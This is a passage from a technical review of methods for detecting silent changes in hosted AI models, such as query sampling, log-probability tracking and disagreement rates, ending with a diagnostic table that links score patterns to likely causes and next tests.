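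Cacioli used simulation to set his margin in advance, at a change of 0.016 in AUC. The actual changes with temperature were at least four times that, so he had to reject his prediction. Without a preset margin, the smaller changes would have been easy to dismiss as negligible. For a version comparison, the margin should depend on how the model is used, for example on how many extra errors users could tolerate.

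### Monitoring hosted models

Full comparisons cost too much to run every day, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to detect a change. In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) compared the accuracy of commercial services for speech, sentiment and facial emotion in spring 2020 with their accuracy in spring 2021. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of 36 combinations of service and dataset.

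The MASA method estimates how each cell of the answer table has changed since an earlier measurement. It groups labelled items by correct answer and difficulty, then sends more queries from the groups where the service's answers vary most. For a yes/no service that answers yes to a share p of a group, this variation is √(2p(1 − p)), which is largest when p is one half. MASA needed 51% to 94% fewer queries than random sampling to get within a 1% error. On one set of reviews, it showed that Amazon's service had improved mainly by recognising more negative texts, while recognising slightly fewer positive ones.

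MASA requires labelled items, a small number of possible answers, and fixed data. Its split of queries between yes and no items is also poorly suited to estimating d′. The later version in the worked example has a hit rate of 0.401 and a false-alarm rate of 0.040. With one difficulty level, MASA would allocate about 71% of its queries to yes items. The estimate of d′ depends heavily on the rare false alarms, so the best split would allocate about 64% to no items. With 400 queries, the standard error of d′ is 0.23 under MASA's split and 0.18 under an even split.

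Some newer methods don't need correct answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes one that sends a model the single letter "x" and records the log probabilities of the first token of its reply. A statistical test then compares the averages from two periods. In trials on small open models, this could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a short algebra test. The team monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. No provider confirmed what had changed.

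The method works only where the provider returns log probabilities, which was true of 23% of the access points reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this requirement by finding "border inputs", prompts on which small changes in the model readily change the output, and tracking the replies. It reports similar accuracy at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best method that uses only text. Both methods can detect a change, but they can't distinguish a new response criterion from lost knowledge, or a retrained model from new hardware.

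Disagreement rates show how many answers changed, but they need a baseline from repeated runs of the same version. In the 2023 study, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey differed between the March and June versions. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, 2.8% of answers differed between the March runs and 7.0% between the June runs. This is clear evidence of a change, but a disagreement rate doesn't show the direction of a change. Kübler and colleagues found that one compressed Llama model disagreed with the original on 8.7% of questions with no detectable loss of accuracy, while another disagreed on 9.0% and was significantly less accurate.

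*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) suggests that companies write "production contracts" with minimum scores for each kind of risk, and block any update that falls short. They tested this on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, each run three to five times. Results were more stable for login and database code than for structured output. One function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect an unannounced change, but they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so the failure may have been chance.

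They acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition, but the choice of threshold matters a great deal when tests are small. If a contract requires 95% on 20 prompts, a version with a true pass rate of 90% will meet it 39% of the time. A contract for yes/no answers also needs separate minimums for yes and no items, or a version that defaults to one answer may satisfy it.

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists instability under updates as one of six risks that need their own tests, since a medical product can change without any edit to its code. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends that operators report drift after updates for the whole system, including document search, memory and human review, and weigh errors by the harm they do. System-level scores are close to what users experience, but they can change when the model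 hasn't. Neither proposal includes a way to separate response bias from skill.

### From pattern to next test

After an alarm or a failed gate shows that something changed, an analyst can use the answer table and the saved replies to narrow down the cause. Several patterns can occur together. The parser, the grader and the serving software are worth ruling out first because checking them takes little effort.

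| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| More unreadable replies | New answer format or a parser fault | Read a sample by hand, then parse all saved replies again |
| Old replies get new scores | Changed grader | Grade both versions together with one dated grader |
| The same snapshot scores differently on another day | Chance, new serving software or a silent update | Repeat the run, then try another host or track log probabilities |
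| Replies are much shorter and the score is lower | Skipped reasoning steps | Use prompts or settings that restore the reasoning |
| H and F move in the same direction, and d′ is steady | Shift in criterion | Compare AUC, then reword the questions and reorder the options |
| H and F move in the same direction, and d′ changes | Shift in criterion with unequal variance, or a real change in skill as well | Collect ratings or probabilities and compare d_a |
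| H falls and F rises | Lost knowledge, or worse use of evidence | Try several prompts and a forced choice; with access to the weights, use probes or brief fine-tuning |
| Fewer wrong answers and more declined questions | Higher threshold for answering | Ask for a best guess on every question |
| The score is steady, but many more answers differ than between repeated runs | Gains and losses that cancel | Break down the changes by correct answer and type of question |
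| No significant change in d′ | Intact skill, or too few items | Check whether the 90% interval fits within the preset margin |
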